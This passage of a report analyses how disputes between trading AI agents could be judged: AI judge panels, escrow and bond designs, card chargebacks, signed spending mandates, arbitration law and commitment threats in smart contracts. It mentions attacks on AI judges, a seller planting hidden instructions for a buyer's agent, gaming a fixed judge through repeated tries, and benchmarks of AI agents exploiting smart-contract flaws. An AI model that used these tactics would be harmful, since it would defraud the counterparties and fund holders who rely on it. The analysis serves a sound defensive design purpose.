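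Kohli summarises this as an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have an effective number of 2.2, and adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. People often disagree about the items used in the test, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. This also makes the items a fair stand-in for disputes, because buyers and sellers rarely fight over clear cases.

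Stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On one dataset, the models averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote raised accuracy to 93.3 percent. On a second dataset, about safe and unsafe answers, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, while the individual models averaged 71 percent. Adding weaker open models made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel of eleven was right only 91.5 percent of the time on the first dataset. The added models disagreed with the strong ones partly because they were wrong more often.

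Asking one model repeatedly can help slightly, since its answers vary. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) asked a small model to check each of 300 claims five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority vote got 196 right, and a single check got 186. Giving the same model several roles in a mock tribunal used about as much compute as the five checks but got only 164 right. *SLMJury* (2026) also found little benefit from deliberation. Its best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, and no debate between judges did better than its strongest member alone.

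Panels of AI judges look more useful against deliberate manipulation, because text written to fool one model may not fool another. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 39 percent of the time against panels of three different models and 19 percent against panels of seven. A buyer has more reason to pay for several different judges if it is worried about hidden instructions, but is probably better off paying for the best single judge it can find if its concern is honest mistakes.

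### Ways to appoint the judge

Several designs compete to fill this role, at very different stages of development.

| Design | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator, as in ERC-8183 | One address that the buyer names | Draft standard with sample code |
| Procedure Manifests | AI models and prompts that both sides fix in advance | Early draft |
| Kleros | Paid human jurors | Live |
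| Challenge period with matching bonds | Nobody, unless someone objects | Live for prediction markets |
| Circle's Arc project | AI and human arbitrators | Proposed |

**A single evaluator** is the cheapest to set up, but it has to rule on every job, and a seller that cheats in the hope of a mistaken ruling risks no wager. Suppose the evaluator has GPT-6 Sol's error rates from Li's study. A seller that cleans the dataset carefully spends 60, gets paid 78 percent of the time and earns 18 on average after costs. One that runs the crude script spends 10, gets paid 40 percent of the time and earns 30. Cheating earns more here, although honest work would earn more with the same evaluator in Schwartzbach's contract with a wager of 100. Without a wager, honest work in this example earns more only if a + b is below one half.

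*RFC: Procedure Manifests*, a 2026 proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, would have the buyer and seller specify in their contract how AI models will judge the work. The contract would list the requirements, the models, their exact prompts, the number of runs, the admissible evidence and who wins if the result is unclear. Either side could run this procedure before complaining, so both should be able to predict the ruling, which should prevent most disputes.

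The discussion that followed showed how hard it is to specify a procedure completely. One participant found that an early draft didn't say how to combine the judges' confidence scores. For the same verdicts and scores, the mean was 0.81 and the median was 0.69. The threshold was 0.7, so one method paid the seller and the other refunded the buyer. The revised draft ignores confidence scores. Another participant had used an AI judge in a delivery contract and found that about 4 percent of verdicts changed when the same model judged the same evidence again. The changes were in borderline cases, which are also the ones people dispute.

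The revised draft treats any disagreement among the judges as unresolved and lets a default rule decide. That rule can strongly favour one side, so negotiating it is in effect negotiating the price. For example, if three independent judges each err 20 percent of the time and the default favours the buyer, bad work wins all three votes less than 1 percent of the time, but good work fails to win all three 49 percent of the time. The wager then has to be between 95 and 105, and a buyer that complains falsely loses only about 2 on average.

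Because verdicts vary between runs, whoever runs the judge could also cheat by running it twenty times and submitting only the five most favourable results, all of them genuine. Participants suggested numbering the permitted runs in advance and having the model's provider sign a receipt for each. One then pointed out that the provider could sign two different results for the same run, so it would also have to refuse to repeat a run. The draft has no settled answer yet.

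A seller that can run the judge privately can keep editing bad work until it passes. If each version of the crude file has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, a seller that tries ten versions has an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass. A buyer that reruns the judge on that version will get the same wrong verdict. Fixing the judge in advance makes rulings predictable but also easier to game. Requiring the judge to also examine random samples that the seller cannot foresee would make gaming harder.

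**Kleros** draws human jurors at random for each case from people who stake its tokens for a chance to serve. It pays jurors who vote with the majority and penalises the rest, because a flat fee would reward them for voting without reading anything. The idea is that jurors who can't confer will expect each other to vote for the truth, and so will vote for it themselves. Federico Ast, who co-wrote Kleros's technical paper, gives the example of a $500 dispute with an anonymous party. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, already sends some customer complaints to Kleros, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

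The payment rule rewards agreement, which is the same as accuracy only if jurors expect each other to be accurate. Schwartzbach wrote in 2020 that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so there was no way to tell which wagers would work with it. Human jurors do have one advantage over AI panels. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on the dataset where the nine models were worth 2.2. Jurors could lose this advantage if they start asking the same chatbot, and the payment rule gives them a reason to, because copying a popular model is an easy way to vote with the majority. (Jurors may also take bribes, a separate problem.)

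**A challenge period**, like the one in the Agentic Settlement Protocol, can also require bonds. The seller posts a bond when it delivers and gets it back with the payment if nobody posts a matching bond before the deadline. If someone does, an arbiter decides who gets both bonds. With bonds of 100 and an arbiter that errs 20 percent of the time, a seller that delivers the crude file and is challenged loses 50 on average. In Schwartzbach's contract, it could concede and lose only the 10 it spent on the script. Bonds therefore deter bad work more strongly, but a seller that would forfeit its bond by conceding has a strong reason to contest the challenge, so more cases reach the arbiter. Bad work can also pass the deadline unchallenged, because some flaws, like wrong labels, can take time to appear.

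UMA, which settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, works this way, and the final step is a vote of its token holders. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) asked five leading models to predict the outcome of 259 disputed markets from information available before the ruling. The models could approximate UMA's decisions, though some were much less reliable than others. The test measured agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong.

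Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, wants to set up a court that combines AI and human judges. Its blockchain, Arc, went live in September (Roberts, *The corporate blockchain wars are heating up as Circle's Arc goes live*, 2026), but the court is still only a plan. In an October interview, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said AI and human jurors or arbitrators would review disputed work before the payment is released, with stakes as security (EconoTimes, *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*). A rival effort, Internet Court, launched in July as an open standard backed by 27 companies (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026).

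A mixed court has to decide which cases its human members hear, since their time may cost more than most trades between agents are worth. Sending them only the cases on which the AI judges disagree would limit that cost but miss errors the models share. In Kohli's test, the nine models were unanimous on about a third of the items and wrong on 9 percent of those. Humans would also need to review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, or hear appeals from losing parties willing to pay for them.

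## Payment networks, marketplaces and legal arbitration

Card networks and arbitration bodies already settle disputes between strangers, and they have powers that a smart contract lacks. A network can reverse a payment weeks after it went through and ban a seller that cheats. An arbitration award lets the winner ask a court to seize the loser's property. These powers work only if someone knows which person or company the agent acts for.

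### How a card network reverses a payment

Suppose the buyer's agent pays $100 for the cleaned dataset by card, and its principal later finds that many labels are wrong. The principal complains to the issuer, the bank that provided the buyer's card. The issuer can file a chargeback, which is a demand for a refund on a listed ground such as "not as described". The acquirer, the bank that collects card payments for the seller, then takes the $100 from the seller's account. The seller can accept this or contest it with evidence, such as the order and the delivery log. If the banks still disagree, the card network rules on the case and the loser pays the network's fees.

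Those fees work a little like the wager in Schwartzbach's contract, but a buyer can make a false claim and give up before the last stage without risking the fees. Bank staff are also no better than anyone else at telling whether a label is right. However, chargebacks give hidden flaws more time to appear, because buyers commonly have about 120 days to complain, compared with around 72 hours for some services under the Agentic Settlement Protocol. They are also harder for a seller to escape. If the seller empties its account and disappears, the acquirer has to cover the claim.

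That liability gives acquirers a reason to check who their sellers are, hold back part of a risky seller's takings, and drop sellers that attract many chargebacks. Mastercard keeps a list of the businesses that acquirers have dropped, with their owners' names, and other acquirers consult it before taking on a new client. An agent can change its name for free, but it still needs the backing of a company and a willing acquirer. Card networks therefore largely avoid the problem of disposable identities, but they also exclude sellers that nobody can identify.

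The chargeback system already handles many disputes. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* cites a forecast of 324 million chargebacks a year by 2028, excluding any extra disputes that agents cause.

### The signed record of what an agent may buy

Agents create a new kind of dispute, in which the customer says they never asked for what the agent bought. The bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, specified in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, is meant to record that authorisation. So is *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a related design that Mastercard developed with Google. Both companies have handed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards.

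Mastercard gives the example of a user who wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. With the two designs combined, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The user's bank or wallet signs a credential that links the user's card to a key on the user's phone. It lasts about a year.
2. The user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls. The phone signs them together with the agent's public key, and the approval lasts between a day and a month.
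3. The agent chooses a racket and balls, and the shop signs the finished cart.
4. The agent signs one record for the shop and another for the card network. Both contain the hash of the same cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and limits with ordinary code and return signed receipts.

If the user is present at checkout, the user signs the final cart and the agent only passes it on.

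AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker, so ordinary code does the checking. To stop an agent from buying several carts with one approval, AP2 forbids it to present the approval again unless the first attempt failed. This rule is hard to enforce with such checks because a hijacked agent could ignore it, and two shops that share no records would not notice. The bank or wallet that releases the card details sees both attempts, so it is better placed to catch them.

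The records cover only some of what the user wanted. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop, but Mastercard treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. An agent that buys a child's racket for $290 therefore breaks none of the enforceable limits. Similarly, a company's agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026).

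### Who bears the loss

Three things could go wrong with the racket, and the signed records help with only one of them. US consumer law treats debit and credit cards differently. The table follows the interpretation in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, and adds the usual federal rules on faulty goods.

| What happened | What the signed records show | Debit card | Credit card |
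|---|---|---|---|
| The agent spent $340 | It broke a limit | The law presumes the user authorised it | The user is liable if the agent appeared to have authority |
| The agent bought a child's racket for $290 | It kept to every enforceable limit | The law presumes the user authorised it | The user is probably liable |
| The racket arrived broken | Nothing about its condition | Federal law gives no claim against the bank | The user can dispute goods not delivered as agreed |

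The debit rule is harsh because giving an agent the means to pay counts as authorising whatever it does with them, even outside its instructions. The credit rule depends on what authority the agent appeared to others to have, so a signed record could change the result. A shop that received a $300 limit would struggle to argue that the agent appeared free to spend $340. In the case of the child's racket, the same kind of record helps the shop because it shows that the purchase was validly approved and within the limit.

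Card networks' rules are more generous than federal law. They allow chargebacks for faulty goods on debit cards as well as credit cards, and they promise that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions. That promise does not help a user whose agent made a foolish purchase with valid authority. American Express has committed to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Financial IT. At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on the companies most able to reduce such errors, though they would presumably charge for the risk or refuse to let their agents make large purchases.

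Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies how to decide a dispute. AP2 explains how to check that the records are genuine but leaves the ruling to others. In Mastercard's announcement of Verifiable Intent, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises an audit trail that will resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The trail should do this when the dispute is about whether the agent had permission to buy, but it doesn't help when the agent had permission and the dataset it bought was badly cleaned.

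Mastercard's newer service for trade between machines mainly protects sellers. Mastercard's *Powering machine commerce with trust* gives the example of a coffee shop that asks an agent to build its website. The agent proposes a plan and a budget, the owner approves a spending limit, and a smart contract records the limit. The agent then pays photographers, writers and hosting companies with signed vouchers, which they later redeem in batches, and Mastercard guarantees the settlement.

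Such a guarantee would stop the buyer in the dataset trade from taking the file without paying, but the seller would still earn more from the crude script than from careful work. Mastercard describes limits on what the agent can spend, but not how the coffee shop would get its money back for a website that doesn't work.

### Terms that both sides can prove

A signed spending limit records what a principal told its own agent, but a dispute over quality depends on what the buyer and seller promised each other. Two agents that settled their terms in a chat may have no agreed record of those promises. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger on June 24, 2026 to address this gap. Contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

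The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a procedure in which the buyer's agent downloads the terms before committing and checks that their hash matches the one the seller quoted. The payment then carries that hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later dispute the terms, either side can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the payment. For example, if a seller promised at most 1 percent wrong labels but later produces a contract that allows 5 percent, that contract's hash will not match the one in the payment.

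The terms can also name the governing law and the body that will hear disputes. The protocol leaves that choice to the parties, who may prefer escrow or a check before payment. Its pre-launch documentation, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, recommends such checks for frequent, cheap purchases, where a later dispute would cost more than it could recover. The AAA says that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. The protocol also does not establish whether 1 percent or 3 percent of the labels are wrong.

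### A draft procedure for disputes

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. A valid cryptographic record can prove that an agent performed certain actions, but not that those actions fulfilled the contract. The protocol therefore separates disputes that code can settle, such as a broken signature or a purchase outside the agent's authority, from disputes about meaning and quality, which go to an arbiter. Agents may flag a problem, but only their principals can file a case.

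Before work starts, the contract lists the tests the work must pass. These can be automatic checks or a note that a person must review the work. In the draft's example, the buyer has 72 hours to object, after which the money goes to the seller. ERC-8183 does the opposite and refunds the buyer if nobody acts. A panel of AI arbiters rules on disputes of up to $1,000 within four hours, and humans hear larger ones.

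The draft is unclear about how to handle useless work that passes every automatic test. Under one passage, code settles the case as soon as the tests pass. Another passage lists "formally compliant but unfit" work among the disputes that must go to an arbiter. If the test for the dataset only counts duplicates, the seller would be paid for bad labels under the first passage but would have to defend them to an arbiter under the second.

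The filing fee is also too low to deter some false claims. It is 10 percent of the price, with a minimum of $1, and the winner gets it back. On the $100 dataset, a buyer who received a good file could risk $10 to recover $100. If the panel errs 20 percent of the time, a false complaint earns the buyer $12 on average. By Schwartzbach's formula, a 10 percent fee deters false claims only if the panel errs less than about 9 percent of the time. The draft also returns half the fee to losers who bring new evidence, which lowers that threshold further. On a 10-cent purchase, however, the $1 minimum deters valid complaints, because a cheated buyer with an 80 percent chance of winning would lose 12 cents on average by filing.

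Stone's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. It expires in March 2027. The April version was labelled "Standards Track", which indicated only the status Stone hoped it would reach, and the September version is labelled "Informational". Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the pool of arbiters. A competing draft, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, also proposes a machine-readable procedure.

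### Whose contract it is

An arbiter or court can make someone pay only if the agent's promise binds its principal, which it does in most commercial settings. The American Arbitration Association notes that US law has long allowed electronic agents to form contracts even when no person reviewed the terms. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

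The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) set out rules for international use in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. One party cannot rely on an action by the other's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

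That rule would matter if a seller hid an instruction in the dataset for the buyer's agent to record the work as complete. The agent's approval would count as the buyer's, but the seller could not rely on that approval because the seller had planted the instruction. But a model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the buyer would still have to find the hidden instruction and show who put it there.

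The best-known case about trades between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault stopped its software from posting its usual prices, and the exchange began automatically closing some customers' positions by buying ether at the best price still on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

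Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a mistake about the terms can undo a contract if the other side knew of it. A program has no knowledge of its own, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed. He had not set the fallback price expecting anyone to trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible, so it had breached them by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

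The decision fits language-model agents poorly because the majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they did exactly what their programmers had set them to do. Nobody sets a language model's offers in advance like this, so a court would have to decide whether to examine the beliefs of the developer, the company running the agent or the person who gave it the task. The Model Law's test, whether the other side should have known, is easier to apply to such agents and looks closer to Mance's approach. The case also matters to any marketplace that plans to cancel its agents' bad trades, since its terms need to clearly allow this.

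### Collecting from an anonymous wallet

An arbitration award is easiest to collect when the loser is identifiable and has a bank account. Most countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce awards made abroad, so the winner can seek enforcement wherever the loser has assets. But the court needs a party to enforce against, and it can refuse if that party never received proper notice of the case. A blockchain address alone doesn't identify the party or ensure that it receives notice. If the winner has only an address, the amount it can recover depends mostly on where the money is held.

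| Where the money is | Who can act on the award |
|---|---|
| In an escrow contract that obeys the arbiter | The contract pays the winner without a court |
| In an account at a cryptocurrency exchange | The exchange, if a court orders it to freeze the account and identify the owner |
| In a private wallet, as a token its issuer can freeze, such as USDC | The issuer can freeze it, but the winner still needs a way to get paid |
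| In a private wallet, as bitcoin or ether | Only whoever holds the key |

Courts have acted against people they could not name. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the English High Court froze bitcoin that an insurer had paid to unidentified hackers as a ransom. Investigators had traced most of it to the exchange Bitfinex, which could obey the order. If the coins had stayed in a private wallet, the order would have legally bound the hackers but would not have moved the coins. A buyer dealing with an anonymous seller should therefore keep the payment in escrow until the dispute period ends, because the buyer may not be able to recover the money afterward.

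Courts are less certain to enforce an award that an AI made alone. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) explains that the AAA has launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases decided only on documents. Human arbitrators keep the final decision in the AAA's AI-assisted work, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how much automation federal arbitration law permits. A ruling by Stone's AI panel could move money already in escrow, but it might be of little use if the winner has to take the loser to court.

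### How a marketplace shapes the deals

A marketplace can enforce deals, and it also influences which sellers an agent meets. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. Customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, and the businesses' agents answer them. The customer's agent does not know at first which businesses can meet its request or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay.

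With ideal search results, leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. A seller with a crude script could therefore win the dataset job by answering before a careful seller had finished its estimate. Escrow would not correct this, because it protects buyers only after they have chosen a seller.

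The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The basic market also had no refunds or reviews, so the experiments don't show whether the threat of a chargeback would discourage sellers who reply quickly but do poor work. They do suggest that the order in which a platform delivers offers can change who gets the work, even if the platform doesn't intend to favour anyone. A platform could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a few seconds and delivering them together in random order. An agent might still prefer the offer it read first, but sellers would no longer gain that position by replying before they had looked at the job.

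## Smart contracts as binding commitments, and the threats they allow

A smart contract can remove the option to cheat, whereas banks, courts and marketplaces mostly act after someone has cheated. For example, a buyer that has paid into an escrow contract cannot take its money back once the evaluator approves the work. This power to commit makes both an agent's promises and its threats believable. The commitment can still fail if the code is flawed or if someone with access changes it.

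### What a contract can enforce

Every computer that maintains a blockchain runs a contract's program on the same inputs and gets the same result, so no single operator can pay out money that the program keeps locked. The contract controls only what it holds, so it can't take money from the seller's other accounts or make the seller clean the dataset. It also has no access to events outside the blockchain, so it relies on reports of them and can pay out on a false report even when the program runs correctly.

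An agent can therefore commit directly to a payment, but it can commit to work only by staking money that it loses if it doesn't deliver. In the dataset trade, losing a stake of more than 60 would outweigh what the seller gains by taking a prepayment and delivering nothing, provided that someone reliable reports to the contract whether a proper file arrived.

Nobody can modify a smart contract's code after deployment, but the service that people use can often be changed. The usual description of smart contracts as unmodifiable, repeated in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), is therefore reliably true only of the code. Many services use a proxy, a small contract that holds the money at a fixed address and gets its rules from a second contract. An administrator can change the rules by pointing the proxy to a different second contract, while the address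 and the money stay where they are. Of the 541 past attacks on smart contracts collected in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 153 were on contracts that used proxies.

An escrow behind a proxy binds the buyer and the seller but not the administrator. The administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's key, could redirect the 100 halfway through a job. A compulsory delay on changes reduces this risk. If every change takes effect 14 days after it is announced and no job lasts more than 10 days, an agent that finds no pending changes before it starts knows that the rules will hold until it finishes.

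Even a contract with no administrator depends on the people who run the blockchain. In 2016, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a software change that moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Such rescues are rare, and the community would not organise one for a dataset.

### Threats that carry themselves out

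*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then trigger a nuclear war that ruins them both. Threatening war achieves nothing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the first player keeps the coin. But if the second player can install a machine that automatically starts the war unless it gets the coin, the first player hands the coin over and the war never happens.

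Landis and Schwartzbach use "absolute commitment" for a commitment that a player can't withdraw and that can depend on what the other players commit to. Smart contracts make such commitments possible because their code is public and one contract can check another. The check can be simple, because a contract that makes a demand only has to test whether the other agent's contract is exactly the one demanded, without working out what that contract would do.

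Landis and Schwartzbach use this idea to attack the two-deposit escrow for finished files, in which a hash check settles complaints and honest trade is normally the equilibrium. Suppose the deposits are 50 each and the seller can commit first. The seller commits to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to complaining about the right one. If the buyer refuses, it gets the wrong file, complains, recovers its money and ends up with 0. If it complies, it gets the right file, complains falsely and loses its deposit, which leaves it with 30. The buyer therefore complies, although honest trade would have given it 80.

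In their simplified version of the escrow, the file passes through the contract, so a program can control which file the seller submits. If the seller sends the file directly, no program on the blockchain can control it, but the seller can make the same threat with money. Suppose it deposits an extra 500 that it will lose if the buyer accepts the delivery. The table gives the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

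| | Buyer free to choose | Buyer bound to complain |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends right file** | 80, −400 | 30, 100 |
| **Seller sends wrong file** | 0, −50 | 0, −50 |

The seller now does better by sending the wrong file to a buyer that is not bound and the right file to one that is. A buyer that understands this will bind itself, perhaps by depositing 500 of its own funds, which it loses if it accepts.

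The attack works only if both agents can commit. If only the seller can, it has to send a file before the buyer has decided anything, and a buyer that receives the right file will accept it. The seller also has to commit first. If the buyer has already committed to accepting the right file and complaining about any other, it cannot give in to the threat, so the seller gains nothing by making it. Finally, the deposit has to be below 80, because with a larger one, complying would leave the buyer with less than the 0 it gets by refusing.

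Finally, the seller has to be spiteful, since it earns 100 whether or not the buyer complains. Landis and Schwartzbach ignore transaction fees and assume "weakly malicious" agents, which harm the other side whenever doing so costs them nothing. Even a small fee would deter a seller with no stronger motive.

A larger deposit is less of a defence in the original escrow, because the seller can threaten to send junk that nobody can decrypt. This threat works only for deposits below 180, because the buyer can instead accept the junk and lose only 100. Landis and Schwartzbach, however, conclude that it works whatever the deposit. If the deposit is above 80, the seller must also make the threat after the buyer has paid in, because otherwise the buyer can walk away. With a deposit of 150, for example, a buyer that has already paid in loses 70 by complying and 100 by accepting junk.

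A seller could use the same power for profit rather than spite. Landis and Schwartzbach's game has no side payments, but if the seller could demand one, it could bind itself to send the wrong file unless the buyer paid another 70. The buyer would keep 10 by paying and get 0 by refusing, so it would pay. The escrow was supposed to fix the price at 100, but the seller would in effect receive 170. A buyer that had already bound itself to pay nothing extra would be safe from this threat. Committing first is therefore an advantage, and agents that can deploy contracts in seconds may race to do it.

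Commitments can also help one side of a market collude against the other. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example from their earlier work on the fees users pay to get transactions into the next block of a blockchain. One user can commit to a scheme in which its own transaction goes in free and the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, at the expense of the operator who would have collected the fees.

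### Which contracts resist such threats

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when its players gain the power to make absolute commitments, one after another and in any order. It is k-resilient if this holds for every group of k players. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with a leader and followers in the 1930s. The two-deposit escrow is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because the attack requires both sides to be able to commit. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when k players can commit is also resilient when fewer can, so a designer needs to test only the case in which everyone can.

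For two players who see each other's moves, an efficient algorithm finds every outcome that the one who commits first (the leader) can force on the other (the follower), who can also commit. Game theorists call this set the inducible region. The algorithm works backward from the end of the game:

1. At each possible ending, list that outcome.
2. Where the follower chooses between two branches, keep an outcome from one branch only if the other branch's list has an outcome that is worse for the follower.
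3. Where the leader chooses, keep both branches' lists. Add any outcome further down that the follower prefers to something on those lists, because the leader can threaten the follower with the worse one.
4. At the start of the game, let the leader pick the outcome on the list that it likes best.

In the two-deposit escrow, a buyer with the right file can accept and get 80 or complain and get 30, so only 80 stays on the list. With the wrong file, only the 0 from complaining stays. At the seller's choice, the list contains 80 and 0, and the algorithm adds 30 because the buyer prefers it to 0. The seller earns 100 whether the buyer gets 80 or 30, so a spiteful seller picks 30. To test for full resilience, a designer runs the algorithm once with each side as leader.

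The wager contract passes this test. Schwartzbach designed it, so he had an interest in the result, but the proof is short enough to check. Suppose that the price and the wager are both 100 and the arbiter errs 20 percent of the time, which is within the limits that make honesty an equilibrium. A seller could again threaten not to deliver unless the buyer binds itself to complain falsely. But the arbiter might believe the false complaint, and the seller would then lose both the price and its wager. The seller therefore expects 60 from the dispute, 40 less than from an honest sale. The threat would cost the buyer 60, but a weakly malicious seller harms others only when doing so costs it nothing, so it would not make the threat.

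Landis and Schwartzbach's second reason is that the buyer would rather refuse than comply. But if the buyer's gain includes the file it keeps after losing a dispute, the buyer expects to gain 20 by complying and lose 40 by refusing, so it would comply. The seller's own loss is therefore the only real protection.

That protection disappears if the seller can ask for money. A seller that binds itself to withhold the file and fight any complaint could demand up to 120 from a buyer that has already paid in, because a buyer that refuses would expect to lose 40 instead of gaining 80. Stackelberg resilience covers only the moves included in the game that a designer tests, so a contract can pass and still be open to extortion through a payment that the designer left out.

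The test also becomes impractical for larger games. With three or more players and some hidden moves, deciding whether a game is even 1-resilient is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns a logical circuit into a three-player game in which one player gains by committing exactly when some input makes the circuit output "true". A fast test for resilience would therefore also solve this circuit problem, for which no fast method is known. With no limit on the number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if all moves are visible, and PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be harder still. These are worst-case results, so a particular marketplace may still be easy to analyse. But a designer who has checked an escrow for two agents cannot assume that it stays safe when hundreds of agents with their own contracts use it.

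### When the code is faulty

A contract can also fail because its program does not do what its programmers intended. Anyone who finds the flaw can take the money while following the code exactly, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. The attackers in Huang and colleagues' 541 cases took about $1.1 billion in total, with a median of $49,000 per case.

AI agents can now find and exploit some of these flaws cheaply. Huang and colleagues tested several models on copies of blockchains as they stood at the time of past attacks. The best scores were 37.5 percent for locating the flaw, 43.7 percent for exploiting it when the model was told roughly where it was, and under 25 percent for repairing it. Many repairs stopped the attack but also broke the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the patches also let legitimate transactions through.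 In an escrow contract, a patch that blocks both would prevent the theft but also stop legitimate users from withdrawing their money.

AI agents have improved particularly fast at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built from 120 flaws that human auditors had found. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on exploiting flaws, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent. The best rates were 45.6 percent for finding flaws and 41.5 percent for fixing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found errors in the test, including at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

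Models may also have seen the answers during training. To rule this out, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 real attacks that happened after the models' training. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them made a profit. About two months later, in May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 flaws in a set that became public after its training data ended. The model worked in a simulation and had eight tries at each flaw. The two tests used different flaws, so they don't measure the rate of progress exactly, but the strongest models can now exploit flaws that became public after their training.

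Copied answers still inflate some scores. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 203 public cases, changing the steps needed to reach each flaw but not the flaw itself. Agents that had the published answer to the original case did 10.9 percentage points worse, on average, on the altered version. They tested mostly Chinese models, and none of the strongest now available.

AI models are also getting better at repairing flaws in code, though the newest results come from ordinary software rather than smart contracts. In *CWE-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found and fixed flaws without hints in 67 percent of the tasks on its first try. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of an older set of repair tasks, but cautions that the model may have remembered some published fixes and that weak tests may have let some bad fixes through.

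Low costs make even small escrows worth attacking. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's exploits cost an average of $2.39 each. At that cost, an escrow holding $100 is worth attacking if the chance of success is above 2.4 percent. A flaw in widely copied escrow code would expose every contract that uses the code. Low costs also help defenders. GPT-5.5's search for a flaw cost $1.30 per contract, so an agent could afford to scan an escrow before depositing $100 in it, although a clean result would be weak evidence that the escrow is safe.

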